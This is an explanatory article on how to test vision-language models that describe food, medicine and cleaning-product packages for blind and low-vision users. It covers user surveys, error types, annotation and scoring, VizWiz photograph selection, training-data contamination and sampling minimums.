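# Testing how well vision-language models identify food, medicines and household products for blind people

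## How blind people identify products with AI, and what a test must measure

People who are blind (have no sight) or have low vision (sight loss that glasses do not correct) regularly need to find out what a package contains. They can tell a can from a carton by touch, but not a can of pears from a can of peaches of the same size, shape and weight. Many blind users (the short term for both groups) now photograph the package with a phone, send the photo to an AI model through an app, and listen to a description.

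Suppose a blind person has two such cans, one of pears and one of peaches, and wants the pears. She photographs one and hears that it contains sliced peaches in light syrup, so she puts it back and opens the other. If the description was wrong, she has just opened the peaches, and she had no way to tell from how it sounded.

The description came from a vision-language model (VLM), an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. ChatGPT and Gemini both use VLMs. Researchers also call them large multimodal models, and call answering a question about a picture visual question answering. The model's vision encoder converts the photograph into numbers that represent shapes, colours and lettering. A language model combines those numbers with a written instruction and generates its answer one fragment of text at a time, each a probable continuation given the picture and the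 words so far. The caption is the description the model gives before the user asks anything further.

A model trained on many grocery labels can often complete a brand name when the photograph shows only half of it. It can also complete the name wrongly, and its answer is just as fluent when the photograph is blurry.

### The apps, and the other ways to get an answer

Be My AI is the clearest example of an app built around such a model. *Beyond Visual Perception* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first publicly available system of its type designed for people with visual impairments, and dates its official release to 25 September 2023. Be My AI is part of Be My Eyes, an app that also connects blind people with sighted volunteers. According to the company's help page, *Be My AI Image to text assistance*, the user takes a picture with the rear camera, hears a description, and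 can then tap "Ask more" to ask questions or send pictures from other angles.

Be My Eyes' help page, *Using Be My AI*, describes two features that matter when planning a test. The app requests another picture when the first is out of focus or off-centre, or lacks the information the user needs, so retaking photographs is a normal part of using it. It also delivers each reply whole instead of word by word, so users wait longer for longer replies. Even an accurate description of the kitchen counter delays a user who only needs the word "pears". The company tells people not to use Be My AI to scan medicines or read dosages.

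Seeing AI, a free Microsoft app released in 2017, divides its functions into "channels". According to Microsoft's *Seeing AI App Launches on Android*, one channel reads short text aloud as soon as it appears on camera, another scans product barcodes, and a third describes a scene, with a "more info" button that generates a fuller description. Only the fuller description resembles what Be My AI does. Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *It's trained by non-disabled people* that Seeing AI, Be My AI and ChatGPT all used a GPT-4-class model from OpenAI at the time of their study. A test of one underlying model can therefore be relevant to several apps, but it doesn't test the apps themselves, because each adds its own instructions, its own prompts to retake a picture and its own route to human help.

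The newest tools rely less on single photographs. *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility* (Keverenge, 2026) covers the October 2026 launch of Guided Vision, a Google feature that describes a live camera view and gives spoken directions, such as "pan right", "tilt down" or "step back". Google developed it with the visual interpreting service Aira, including more than 1,000 of Aira's testers. Its intended uses include reading tiny labels. Still photographs can show how well the underlying model handles a bad view, but not whether the spoken directions lead the user to a better one.

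Blind users also have ways to identify a product that involve no vision-language model:

- **Sighted volunteers.** Be My Eyes counts more than 7 million of them, available free of charge at any hour. They have no special training.
- **Paid interpreters.** Aira connects callers by video with trained professionals.
- **Barcode readers.** In Seeing AI, according to Microsoft's *Seeing AI app is now available in the iOS App Store*, beeps speed up as the camera nears the code, and the app then reads out the product's name.
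- **Talking prescription labels.** ScripTalk, which Garg and colleagues mention as a more tested technology for medicines, relies on a radio tag (RFID) instead of a photograph of the print.

A barcode reader looks up the product, while a vision-language model infers it from appearance, so a successful scan is much less likely to give a plausible wrong answer. However, a reviewer for the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB), who praised Seeing AI's scanner, noted that finding the barcode on a can or box can be a problem. The scanner can also return only information that somebody has stored. This information is detailed for some health products. Microsoft, for example, worked with the manufacturer Haleon to turn the barcodes on its packages into audio guides. But an ordinary grocery barcode identifies the product line, not the individual can, so it does not show when that can expires.

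*VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) lists four drawbacks of human help: some services charge for it, answers can take minutes, helpers are not always available, and users may expose private matters to a stranger. Evaluators should consider what human help users can get, because the value of a good refusal depends on it. "I cannot read this label" is much more useful to someone who can call a volunteer in the next minute than to someone who cannot.

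### Why ordinary image recognition is a poor guide

A blind user often can't check an AI's caption by looking at the product, as a sighted person would. She may have other evidence, such as the rattle of the contents or a memory of what she bought, but this seldom distinguishes two varieties (flavours, types or versions) of a product from the same brand. A confident error can lead her to eat the wrong food or take the wrong medicine, so a test must count wrong answers separately from admissions that the model doesn't know.

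Blind people's photographs also differ from the pictures that researchers have traditionally used to train and test recognition systems. Those pictures came largely from the web, and Gurari and colleagues point out that somebody had already judged them worth uploading. Blind photographers cannot make that judgement by eye, so their pictures may be blurred or badly lit, a finger may cover the lens, or the product may lie half outside the frame. Cans are difficult even for a careful photographer, because one picture cannot show the whole of a curved label and the date is often on the lid or the base.

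A test must also check the detail that distinguishes one product from another, which may be a single word. Recognition tests commonly check which category an object belongs to, so "can" or "canned fruit" would pass. The woman at the cupboard knew that much from touch and needs the word that names the fruit. The captions "a can of sliced pears in light syrup" and "a can of sliced peaches in light syrup" share seven of their eight words, so a score based on overlapping words would rate the wrong caption highly. Garg and colleagues stopped using the standard automatic caption scores for this reason, because those scores mostly measure how closely one text resembles another.

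Blind people also tend to use AI in a conversation that begins with a caption. *Say It My Way* (2026) studied these conversations. Blind participants used Be My AI in prepared laboratory scenarios, then kept a diary of at least 25 uses in daily life, recording their goals and reflections. A test of captions alone misses information that a follow-up question might have recovered. Captions are still a sensible place to start testing, because a user who hears a complete and plausible caption has little reason to ask for more.

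### The VizWiz photographs and the study built on them

Most research on this problem draws on VizWiz, the name of both an app and the collections of pictures that came from it. A user of the app took a picture, recorded a spoken question about it and waited for a person to reply. *From Image to Language* (2023), a survey of visual question answering, traces the app to a 2010 proposal by Bigham and colleagues, in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, answered the questions. The app was released to the public in May 2011.

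Over four years, 11,045 people asked 72,205 questions in this way, and 48,169 of those questions came from users who agreed to anonymous sharing. Gurari and colleagues built a public dataset from the shared questions. They had workers transcribe the recordings to keep users' voices out of the dataset, and they stripped hidden data, such as location, from the image files. They also removed pictures that might identify someone and recordings that contained no real question. They then collected ten new answers from crowd workers for each of the 31,173 remaining questions. Workers who could not answer could choose "unsuitable image" if the picture was too poor to use, or "unanswerable" if the question could not be answered from the picture. An evaluator of product captions needs a similar distinction between print that the camera captured badly and print that it did not capture at all.

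VizWiz is valuable because its photographs were not staged and the people who took them wanted answers to their questions. However, the photographs date from the first half of the 2010s, so they show the packaging of that period and were taken with its phone cameras. The privacy filter also removed prescriptions, along with faces and bank statements, so a test that relies on VizWiz alone will probably contain few pharmacy labels, which are among the most harmful to misread.

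Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States about identifying products with AI. They then assembled 1,859 product photographs from later VizWiz collections, with a checked record of what each one shows. They ran GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 90B and Molmo 72B on the photographs and marked all 7,436 captions by hand. These models date from 2024 and 2025 and newer ones have overtaken them, so the study's method will stay useful longer than its scores.

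### The order of the work

An evaluator first asks blind people which facts they need about which products, and which errors they already encounter. Without this step, a test tends to measure whatever is easy to mark. The evaluator then chooses photographs, which must include poor ones because many blind users cannot reliably take sharp, centred pictures.

For each photograph, the evaluator then writes a reference record of verified facts about the product, which is used to mark answers. Each fact, such as the brand, variety, dose or expiry date, is a field with a legibility label that records whether the photograph shows it clearly, partly or not at all. It is safest to finish the record before anyone reads a caption, because an annotator who has just read "peaches" may think they see the word in blurred print.

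Suppose the can in the example has the invented brand name Hillside. The photograph clearly shows the brand and the word "pears", but not the base, where the date is. A model's answer about this can may fail in different ways.

| Answer about the can | What the evaluator records |
|---|---|
| "A can of Hillside fruit" | An omission: the user needs the word "pears", the photograph shows it, and the answer leaves it out |
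| "A can of Hillside peaches" | A wrong value: the answer gives the variety incorrectly |
| "A can of Hillside pears, best before June 2027" | An invented detail: the photograph gives no evidence for any date |
| "A can of Hillside fruit, but I cannot tell which kind" | An abstention on the variety, although the print is legible |

Errors of the same kind can differ in how much harm they cause, so each error also gets a separate severity grade based on the harm that could follow if a user acted on it. Using peaches in place of pears may spoil a dessert or set off an allergic reaction, and a wrong medicine dose should be graded as more severe than either.

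A test must count abstentions separately, because a model can avoid errors by rarely answering. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 72 right, its coverage is 80% and its accuracy on the questions it answered is 90%, but it answered only 72% of all the questions correctly. Reporting only the 90% leaves out the 20 questions on which the user got no answer.

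People make all of these judgements and can disagree, so at least two annotators should independently mark some of the same answers. An agreement coefficient measures how much their marks agree beyond chance, and adjudication, by discussion or by a further reviewer, settles the remaining disputes. Although this check comes late in the list of steps, it helps to run it first on a trial batch, as Garg and colleagues did, while unclear instructions can still be fixed. They also hid the models' names from the annotators and shuffled the images. Their procedure gave each caption a final verdict of correct or incorrect, so severity grades and a separate score for abstentions are additions to it.

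The last step is to calculate the score, which depends on what counts as a correct answer. An all-fields score accepts an answer only if every required field is correct. This is stricter than averaging the fields, and it matters because the brand name alone does not help the woman choosing between two cans of the same brand. Suppose a model gets the brand right on 95 photographs out of 100 and the variety right on 80. The average is 87.5%, but the share of photographs with both fields right is at most 80%, and it falls to 75% if the brand and variety errors never occur on the same photograph.

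## What blind users need to know about a product and which errors they report

Most of a model's marks depend on which facts the evaluator has decided the user needs. For a can of Hillside pears, "a can of Hillside fruit" is a bad answer only if those facts include the kind of fruit. If they don't include the expiry date, a model can leave out every date in the test without losing marks. The evaluator therefore needs a list of required facts before choosing any photographs, and should base it on what blind people were trying to find out.

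### From what people were doing to a list of facts

Choosing which facts to test by looking at the photographs mostly rewards models for the easy part of the job, such as reading brand names, which are large and on the front of the package, and annotators rarely disagree about them. Kitchen technology already has this fault. According to *A Contextual Inquiry of People with Vision Impairments in Cooking* (2024), existing systems mostly name an object ("milk bottle") or its group ("vegetables") and leave out facts such as the expiry date.

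Blind people wanted expiry dates and ingredients, but Garg and colleagues, who were all sighted, could not code either reliably from the photographs, so their reference records hold only the product type, brand and variety. Those records made a clean test possible, but even a perfect score would not show that a model can read a date. An evaluator with the same difficulty should keep the date on the list of what users need and report it as untested, so that readers don't assume the list is complete without it.

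The best source for a list of what blind users need to know about a product is their accounts of particular occasions. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app called VisionPal for two weeks. A short questionnaire after each use included the question "What information did you want from the AI?" This is a better starting point than a checklist because it doesn't suggest the answer.

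The evaluator then works out what the person was deciding and which fact they needed to decide it. One of Garg's respondents wanted to wear a particular lipstick and got every detail except the name of the colour, so the required facts for a lipstick include its shade. Another could not find out whether a pack of meat was pork chops or neck bones, so the required fact for meat is the cut. The evaluator needs to define "variety" separately for each class of product, or annotators will have to guess what it covers.

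Professionals who serve blind people can add to the list, but they shouldn't write it alone. In *Co‐Designing Medication Safety Interventions for Community Pharmacy*, Adeyemi, Riste and colleagues (2026) brought together seven people with visual impairments and six pharmacy professionals to discuss medication errors and rank seven possible remedies. The pharmacists' first choice was having a pharmacist go through the medicines with each patient, in person or by phone, but the visually impaired participants ranked it sixth. The groups were very small and ranked remedies rather than facts on labels, so the result suggests only that priorities can differ. The study's voting procedure is still worth copying because each participant gave a ranking privately to a researcher, without knowing how the others had voted.

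Users' needs also differ. *Barriers and Facilitators to Medicines Use in Patients With Vision Impairment*, a qualitative study of patients and caregivers, warns against treating these patients as one group. The same person's needs can also change during a task. A cook in *A Recipe for Success?* (2024) wanted to hear what each object was while first organising ingredients, but not every time after that. So a fact can belong on the list of what users need to know without belonging in every caption. For example, most households don't need allergens in the first sentence, but for some the information is essential.

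### Whom Garg and colleagues asked

The survey ran online in March 2025. Garg and colleagues recruited through their own email lists and those of the National Federation of the Blind and the American Foundation for the Blind. Respondents had to be English-speaking adults living in the United States who used a screen reader (software that reads a screen aloud or sends it to a braille display) and regularly used at least one AI tool to describe images. The researchers tested the questions on two batches of ten people before the main survey. They received 97 responses and kept 86 after removing duplicates, spam and other unusable responses.

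These 86 people are not representative of blind Americans. Seventy-two, more than 80%, had at least a bachelor's degree. Only eight were 65 or older, whereas Adeyemi and colleagues cite a figure of 79% over 65 among people with visual impairments. The study excluded people who had tried AI and given it up, and people with low vision who don't use a screen reader. People who use these tools every week have probably learned to take better photographs and to distrust certain answers, so beginners may well encounter more errors and catch fewer of them.

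Survey respondents reported how they divide tasks between AI and human help. The table gives the number who said they "almost always" or "most often" use only AI.

| Task | Respondents relying mainly on AI |
|---|---|
| Reading a food label | 59 (68.6%) |
| Identifying toiletries and other personal care products | 58 (67.4%) |
| Identifying an unknown item at home | 55 (64.0%) |
| Reading a medicine label | 39 (45.3%) |
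| Checking allergens | 32 (37.2%) |
| Comparing two products side by side | 27 (31.4%) |
| Checking an expiry date | 23 (26.7%) |

The paper prints 27.6% for expiry dates, but 23 out of 86 is 26.7%.

Tests should cover dates even though they are in the bottom row of the table, because the table does not rank needs. People may ask a sighted helper for a date because it matters and AI is bad at finding it. More than half of the respondents (53.5%) leaned towards human help when safety mattered most. Yet nearly half of these respondents rely mainly on AI for medicines, despite warnings like the one from Be My Eyes. A test that leaves medicines out because the instructions forbid them would miss this use.

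### The errors they reported

Respondents then rated how often they met five kinds of error with the tool they used most, from 1 ("never") to 6 ("very frequently").

| Error in the caption | Mean rating | Closest term for marking |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, but missing critical information | 3.82 | Omission |
| Only partly correct | 3.32 | Wrong value |
| Not accurate | 3.24 | Wrong value |
| Extra incorrect details | 3.01 | Invented detail |
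| Completely made up | 2.66 | Invented detail |

Garg and colleagues did not test the differences between these means. The half-point lead for missing information looks reliable, but the gap of 0.08 between partly correct and inaccurate captions is too small to interpret. They did compare Seeing AI users with Be My AI users and found no significant difference in how often the two groups reported errors.

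Some captions were accurate but of little use because they left out details, mostly brand names, varieties and ingredients. One respondent heard that a product was "beans" but not which kind. Another often could not get the exact name of a yogurt.

Some of the false captions were absurd, with green beans identified as spark plugs and a pregnancy test as a pen. The more worrying ones were close to the truth. Garlic powder was identified as turmeric, frozen shrimp as frozen chicken, and agave nectar as maple syrup. One respondent's tool mistook canned pears for canned peaches in a home where the husband is very allergic to peaches. Another respondent heard medicine names "completely different" from those printed on the packet.

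Few respondents had a regular way of catching such mistakes. More than half said they checked product captions with a sighted person "rarely" or less often.

### Why the commonest complaint may not be the commonest error

People can report only the errors they notice. A user who hears "beans" knows at once that the type is missing, but a user who hears a false caption such as "peaches" has no such clue that it is wrong. People in the survey discovered several of the false captions late or by luck. One person began to wonder why a prescription was taking so long to finish and called the pharmacy. Another put on the wrong variety of lotion and learned that it had left a white cast on the skin only when somebody mentioned it.

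Suppose a model describes 100 products, leaves out the flavour of ten and gives the wrong flavour for another ten. A user who notices nine of the omissions and three of the wrong flavours will remember omissions as three times as common, although the two were equally frequent. These numbers are invented, but it is realistic to assume that users miss many errors. In an earlier experiment that Garg and colleagues cite, blind participants caught only half of an object recogniser's mistakes.

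The questionnaire is also biased towards omissions, because it has one item for missing information but splits false information across four. Somebody who is told that garlic powder is turmeric could reasonably report this as "not accurate" or "only partly correct", so each of those items may be rated lower than a single item for "said something false" would have been.

In the diary study, researchers compared the answers with the photographs, so they did not depend on users to spot mistakes. VisionPal ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and participants produced 551 diary entries between October and December 2024. Their follow-up questions included 549 that the photograph could answer. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found false information in 122 of the answers (22.2%), while another 35 (6.4%) were incomplete but contained nothing false. False answers were therefore more common than merely incomplete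 ones, the reverse of the survey's order. When participants asked the app to read text or graphics, the task closest to reading a package, 54 of 156 answers (34.6%) contained something false, such as a wrong cooking time or a dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg.

The two studies, however, measure different things. Garg's respondents were rating captions, while the 22.2% refers to answers to direct questions, where the user has already named the fact she wants and the model is less likely to omit it. VisionPal's opening captions did much better on false statements, with none in 91.8% of entries, but the researchers had limited those captions to one sentence, partly to encourage questions, and did not score them for missing facts. The app also declined to answer 59 questions and ignored four. Counting those as missing information raises the total from 35 to 98 and considerably narrows the gap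 between wrong answers and omissions. The diary also covers everything the participants photographed, from clay sculptures to car stereos. It therefore does not prove that wrong values outnumber omissions in product captions, but it does make it unsafe to assume that omissions are more common just because users say so.

The participants' ratings are consistent with many errors going unnoticed. Average trust was 3.76 out of 5, and only 26 of 446 completed entries received one of the two lowest scores. Those low scores typically came when the participant could check the answer immediately. One man asked whether his cheese had blue mould and was told it had none, but a friend standing nearby could see the mould.

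A second survey appears at first to contradict Garg's. For *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025) recruited 106 people with visual impairments through Prolific, a paid research-participation website. They opened the survey to all the countries where Prolific operates and revised the questions with blind participants. Of those who answered, 87% used AI as a visual assistant or would consider it. Inaccuracy was a leading complaint in the open answers, and respondents often said they also had trouble verifying what the AI told them. When asked to rate a set of problems, they rated misinformation as the most common.

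Missing information was unlikely to rank first in the survey because the rated problems were image quality, language barriers, misinformation, slow responses and bias, with no item for an accurate answer that leaves out what the user needs. In the open answers, the researchers counted "incomplete responses" as a form of inaccuracy, which grouped omissions with false statements. The question also asked for problems that people had experienced or challenges "you think those models face", which mixes experience with reputation, and it concerned visual assistance in general, from chemistry diagrams to facial expressions. The survey is good evidence that false answers worry people well beyond the United States, but it cannot show whether false or missing information is more common in answers about packages.

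The wording of a question can change how people report their own mistakes. Alkhoshaiban, Alolayan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 visually impaired people in Saudi Arabia for *Pharmaceutical Services for Visually Impaired Patients*. Four (12.9%) reported a medication error, but six (19.4%) said they had taken the wrong medicine at least once. These numbers are too small for the percentages to mean much, but at least two people had taken a wrong medicine and did not count it as an error. An evaluator will learn more by asking "Have you ever eaten, taken or used the wrong product?" than by asking about "errors".

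For these reasons, the score should not use the mean of 3.82 as a weight. Users' complaints are strong evidence of which facts a caption must contain, but they don't reliably show how often a model gets those facts wrong or how much harm those errors cause.

### A worked list for a food, a medicine and a cleaner

The evidence is best for food. Besides the brands, varieties and ingredients that Garg's respondents missed, cooks in *A Recipe for Success?* wanted the product's name, expiry date, nutritional information and cooking instructions. Participants in the diary study asked how much sugar a serving contained and checked for allergens. RNIB, a British sight-loss charity, reports that nine in ten people with sight loss find information on packaging difficult or impossible to read, and mentions ingredients, nutrition, prices and instructions.

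Blind users first need to know which medicine they have. Poka, Chanyandura and Witika (2022), in *Challenges faced by blind patients using chronic medication at a tertiary hospital*, surveyed 82 blind patients in South Africa who took long-term medicines, and 60% had trouble locating and identifying them. In the Saudi interviews, the most difficult information about over-the-counter medicines was the dose and its timing (32.3%), followed by side effects and expiry dates (25.8%). Adeyemi and colleagues give a reason to require the brand as well. When a pharmacist switches brands without telling the patient, the new tablets may differ in size or shape, so someone who knows tablets by touch can no longer recognise them.

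The column for cleaners has the weakest evidence. Garg and colleagues included cleaning supplies in their definition of products, and their test photographs include a stain remover and a laundry detergent, but they quote no complaints from respondents about cleaning products. The first three entries for the cleaner come from complaints about products in general, and the rest are an evaluator's inferences from what could go wrong.

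In the table, "Users" marks a fact that blind people asked for or had trouble finding, and "Inference" marks one the evaluator added. The examples are invented.

| Fact | Frozen chicken curry | Box of prescription tablets | Bottle of bathroom cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | Users: a frozen curry | Users: the name of the medicine | Users: a bathroom cleaner |
| Brand | Users: the brand on the box | Users: the brand, especially if it has changed | Users: the brand on the bottle |
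| Variety | Users: chicken, not shrimp | Users: the strength, such as 100 mg or 200 mg | Users: the version, such as spray or concentrate |
| How to use it | Users: cooking time and temperature | Users: how much to take and when | Inference: suitable surfaces, and how far to dilute it |
| What is in it | Users: ingredients and nutrition | Inference: the active ingredient, which two brands may share | Inference: bleach, acid or ammonia |
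| Warnings | Users: allergens | Users: side effects. Inference: the daily maximum, and medicines to avoid | Inference: what not to mix it with, and danger to skin and eyes |
| Expiry date | Users: required | Users: required | Inference: not required |
| Whose it is | Inference: not required | Inference: the patient's name | Inference: not required |

The patient's name is on the list because someone in the pharmacy workshops remarked that tablets sometimes come in plain white boxes, which people can confuse with their pets' medicines. Nobody there asked for the name to be read out, so the need for it is an inference from a real problem.

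Many of these facts will be missing from any single photograph. Side effects, for instance, are often in a leaflet inside the box. Such facts stay on the list, and the legibility label in the reference record keeps a model from losing marks for print it was not shown. Dates, allergens and doses also need their own recording rules.

Facts should keep their "Users" and "Inference" marks through to the results, so that readers can see how a model performs on the facts blind people asked for, excluding those the evaluator added. Before the test begins, the evaluator should ask blind people to correct the draft. The column on cleaning products needs this most, and the evaluator could start by asking what they last picked up by mistake from under the sink.

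## Choosing the photographs

Sharp, centred pictures of packages are easy to download from shop websites. A test that used them would show whether a model can recognise a product, but the model might still fail to identify that product in a photograph that a blind person is likely to take.

### Why the photographs should come from blind people

Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, tested 25 versions of CLIP, an older model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. Each version had to choose the right name for an object from a list. Two of the image collections came from the web, and two came from blind and low-vision people: VizWiz and ORBIT, a set of phone videos. Average accuracy was 66.5% on the web images and 51.5% on the images from blind and low-vision people, a gap of 15 percentage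 points. The gap ranged from 6.7 to 22.8 points across versions.

This result is now mainly of historical interest, because CLIP doesn't write captions and far stronger models now power the apps. The collections also showed different objects, so poor photography does not explain the whole 15-point difference. When Massiceti and colleagues estimated the effect of each flaw separately, blur lowered accuracy by 11 points in ORBIT but only 1 in VizWiz. A test result can therefore depend heavily on which collection of blind people's photographs an evaluator uses.

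Artificial flaws are a poor substitute for real ones, though blurring good pictures by computer would be cheaper. In *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020) ran five existing programs for rating image quality on VizWiz photographs. None could separate pictures people could recognise from those they could not. One likely reason is that developers had trained some of them on artificially distorted pictures, which differ from those spoiled by poor focus, lighting or aim.

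### How crowdworkers labelled the flaws

Chiu and colleagues also had people label the flaws in 39,181 VizWiz photographs, and Garg's team used those labels. Five crowdworkers looked at each photograph. Each worker either described it in one sentence or pressed a button to report that its quality was too poor to recognise the content. The worker then ticked any flaws on a list, which included:

- **Blur:** is the image blurry?
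- **Framing:** does the picture cut off part of something that should be in it?
- **Rotation:** would someone have to turn the picture for "proper viewing"?

The list also included options for pictures that were too bright, too dark or obstructed, for example by a finger, as well as "other" and "no issues". Workers earned 13.2 cents per photograph, so five votes on one photograph cost 66 cents.

Chiu and colleagues accepted a label if at least two of the five workers chose it. By that rule, 41.0% of the photographs were blurred, 55.6% were badly framed and 17.5% needed rotating, but 48.4% had "no issues". The percentages for bad framing and "no issues" add up to 104%, so at least 4% of the photographs received both labels. Two votes are weak evidence of a flaw, and an evaluator should publish the vote counts so that others can apply a stricter rule.

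Garg and colleagues found that two votes identified blur and framing problems well enough, but not rotation. The question about "proper viewing" leaves workers to decide what counts as upright, and they could turn the picture on screen. Two of the researchers therefore judged rotation again. They counted a product as rotated only if both agreed that it was more than 45 degrees from its natural axis, based on the top and bottom of the package and the direction of the print. This excluded slightly tilted cans. The researchers decided that 17 photographs were not rotated, although at least four workers had marked each one as rotated.

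The number of people who report a flaw doesn't measure how bad it is, because five people can all notice slight blur. In *Helping Visually Impaired People Take Better Quality Pictures*, Mandal, Ghadiyaram and colleagues (2023) considered five labels per image too few for training a program to rate quality. They collected about 2.7 million quality judgements on some 40,000 VizWiz photographs and on patches cropped from them. An evaluator could use these data to grade blur, but the data don't cover framing or rotation.

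### From 23,431 photographs to 1,859

Garg and colleagues started with the training portion of VizWiz, the part that its creators released for developing models. The table follows their selection.

| Step | Photographs left | What the step removed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 23,431 | Nothing |
| At least three of five workers could caption the photograph, and it contained text | 14,398 | Unrecognisable pictures and those with no print in view |
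| Workers largely agreed about its quality | 2,599 high-quality, 5,432 low-quality | 6,367 pictures with less decisive votes |
| Researchers saw one suitable product | 729 high-quality, 1,696 low-quality | Rooms, screenshots, money, books, clothing and groups of products |
| Researchers could verify the product | 729 high-quality, 1,130 low-quality | Products they could not identify with certainty |

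Photographs counted as "high-quality" if at least four workers saw no issues and no flaw had more than one vote. The researchers then removed any of these pictures with even mild distortion. Photographs counted as "low-quality" if at least four workers reported the same flaw.

Because the photographs must contain text, the test excludes pictures such as one of a can taken from its blank side. Someone who takes such a picture needs to know that no label is in view, and the test does not measure whether a model would tell her.

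The quality rule excludes 44% of the photographs that passed the first filter. Many of the excluded photographs are probably slightly blurred or slightly cropped, so the study compares very good photographs with clearly flawed ones. That is a sensible way to find out whether flaws matter, but neither group can be used to estimate a model's accuracy on everyday photographs. Combining the groups wouldn't solve this, because the selection rules determined their relative sizes.

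Excluding pictures that show more than one product removes another source of error, since a model may describe the wrong can on a crowded shelf. In ORBIT, CLIP recognised everyday objects 58.9% of the time when they were alone and 50.9% when other items surrounded them. A test with one product per picture is therefore probably easier than real use, and it can't cover the side-by-side comparisons that some users want.

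The last step has the greatest effect on how to read the results. It removed 566 of the 1,696 low-quality product photographs, or one in three. (Up to 17 of them may have moved to the high-quality group after the rotation check, which barely changes the share.) The researchers dropped photographs that showed only a barcode, and any where they were unsure or could not agree on what it showed. They had to do this because nobody can mark a caption without knowing the right answer, but the study's accuracy figures therefore cover only photographs that sighted researchers could identify.

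The vote counts suggest that the hardest photographs were removed. The first filter allowed up to two workers to call a photograph unrecognisable, but none of the 1,130 low-quality photographs that remained had more than one such vote.

The best model, GPT-4.1, captioned about 75% of the 1,130 remaining photographs correctly. Its accuracy on the full 1,696 could range from 50%, if it failed on all 566 missing photographs, to 83%, if it captioned them all correctly. Both extremes are unlikely. The missing photographs were probably harder than the rest, so its accuracy on the full set is more likely to be below 75% than above it.

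When sighted people cannot tell what product a photograph shows, an evaluator may have to drop it from the accuracy score. The evaluator should keep these photographs as a separate set and use them to measure how often a model still names a product confidently.

### What VizWiz leaves out

Most of the brands in Garg's photographs are American, and the packaging is more than ten years old. A model may do better or worse on current packages from another country.

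The removal of private information leaves a bigger gap. Gurari, Li and colleagues (2019), in *VizWiz-Priv*, found private content in about 12% of 44,799 photographs from the app. Before releasing those pictures, they replaced the private areas, including text on pill bottles, with computer-generated content, so the released versions cannot test whether a model reads a prescription correctly. Of the questions users had asked about these photographs, 62% were about the private content, so many of the removed details were ones that people wanted to know.

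Some medicine packages remain. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier study that analysed 265 of them, fewer than half of which were legible. *BIV-Priv-Seg* (2024), a newer collection, has 1,028 photographs covering 16 kinds of private object, but it is designed to test whether models can locate those objects, not whether they can read them.

VizWiz may also be in the training data of the models under test. This contamination can raise a model's score because the model has already been trained on the pictures or their answers. *An Empirical Study on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for MultiModal Large Language Models* (2024) classed VizWiz as unseen by all the models it considered, but *PerceptionLM* (2025) listed 4,900 VizWiz items in its training mix, and *Eagle 2.5* (2025) also included VizWiz. Garg chose the training portion, which increases the risk because developers are free to train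 on it.

This doesn't prove that the four models in Garg's study had seen the photographs. OpenAI and Google don't publish their training data, and Meta describes Llama's only in general terms. The Allen Institute for AI publishes Molmo's, so an evaluator could check that model directly. Every model did much worse on the low-quality pictures, so contamination clearly didn't make the test trivial, but it may have raised the scores by an unknown amount.

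Evaluators can check whether a model's training data contain copies of the test photographs by using a method from *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025). The software converts each picture into a list of numbers and flags pairs whose lists have a similarity of at least 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers used it to compare their training images with 66 public tests, and they released the code. They note that a match does not prove contamination. The method also cannot be used when the training data are secret.

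For a closed model, an evaluator can change the test and see whether the score falls. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) compares scores on original and altered versions of the same test. For packages, an evaluator can take new photographs of some of the same products. A model that does much better on the old photographs than on new ones of similar quality may have been trained on the old ones, although a redesigned label could also explain the difference.

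### Photographing known products

The alternative is to buy the products, record their details and ask blind people to photograph them. ORBIT shows that blind people can build a large collection themselves. For that dataset, 67 blind and low-vision people used their phones to record 3,822 videos of 486 objects.

The main advantage is that the evaluator knows the right answer however bad the photograph is. The evaluator doesn't have to discard a third of the difficult pictures, and can keep photographs of a barcode or a blank side in the test. The evaluator can also read the expiry date from the base of the can and the allergens from the back, which Garg's team could not reliably get from the VizWiz photographs.

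This approach moves much of the work from annotation to collection. Four researchers spent more than three months reviewing and annotating the low-quality VizWiz photographs. Copying the details from the physical package should take minutes, but the evaluator has to recruit and pay participants and deliver the products to them.

The photographs will be less natural than those in VizWiz, because the participants aren't trying to cook dinner or find a painkiller. Instructions can make them even less natural. ORBIT's participants were told to hold the camera close to the object and then move it away, so many of the badly framed images were close-ups. CLIP did better on the badly framed images than on the well-framed ones. To avoid this, the evaluator should hand over products in numbered bags without naming them, let people use their own phones, and ask them to find out what each product is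 in their usual way.

Each participant should then look for one more fact, such as the date, the allergens or the dose. This produces photographs from several sides and shows which side people choose when they don't know where the print is. The evaluator should keep every attempt, because most of Garg's respondents said they usually needed two or three photographs. Scoring the first and last attempts separately would show how much retaking helps.

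### A sampling plan

A random sample of household photographs could easily include too few medicines to show anything about them, so the plan below sets a minimum for each group. These suggested minimums are based on a rule of thumb. If a model makes no errors on *n* independent products, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit at 95% confidence). For example, a model that makes no errors on 100 medicines could still have an error rate of about 3%.

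| Group | Minimum number of products | Highest error rate compatible with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines, at least 30 of them with pharmacy labels | 100 | 3% |
| Foods that contain a common allergen | 100 | 3% |
| Cleaners and laundry products | 60 | 5% |
| Foods without those allergens, and toiletries | 40 | 7.5% |

These are numbers of products, not photographs, because three pictures of the same box are not three independent tests. A model that confuses the box with another brand may do so in all three. The limit also applies separately to each fact. If only 40 of the 100 medicines have a legible dose in any photograph, a perfect score on doses is compatible with an error rate of 7.5%.

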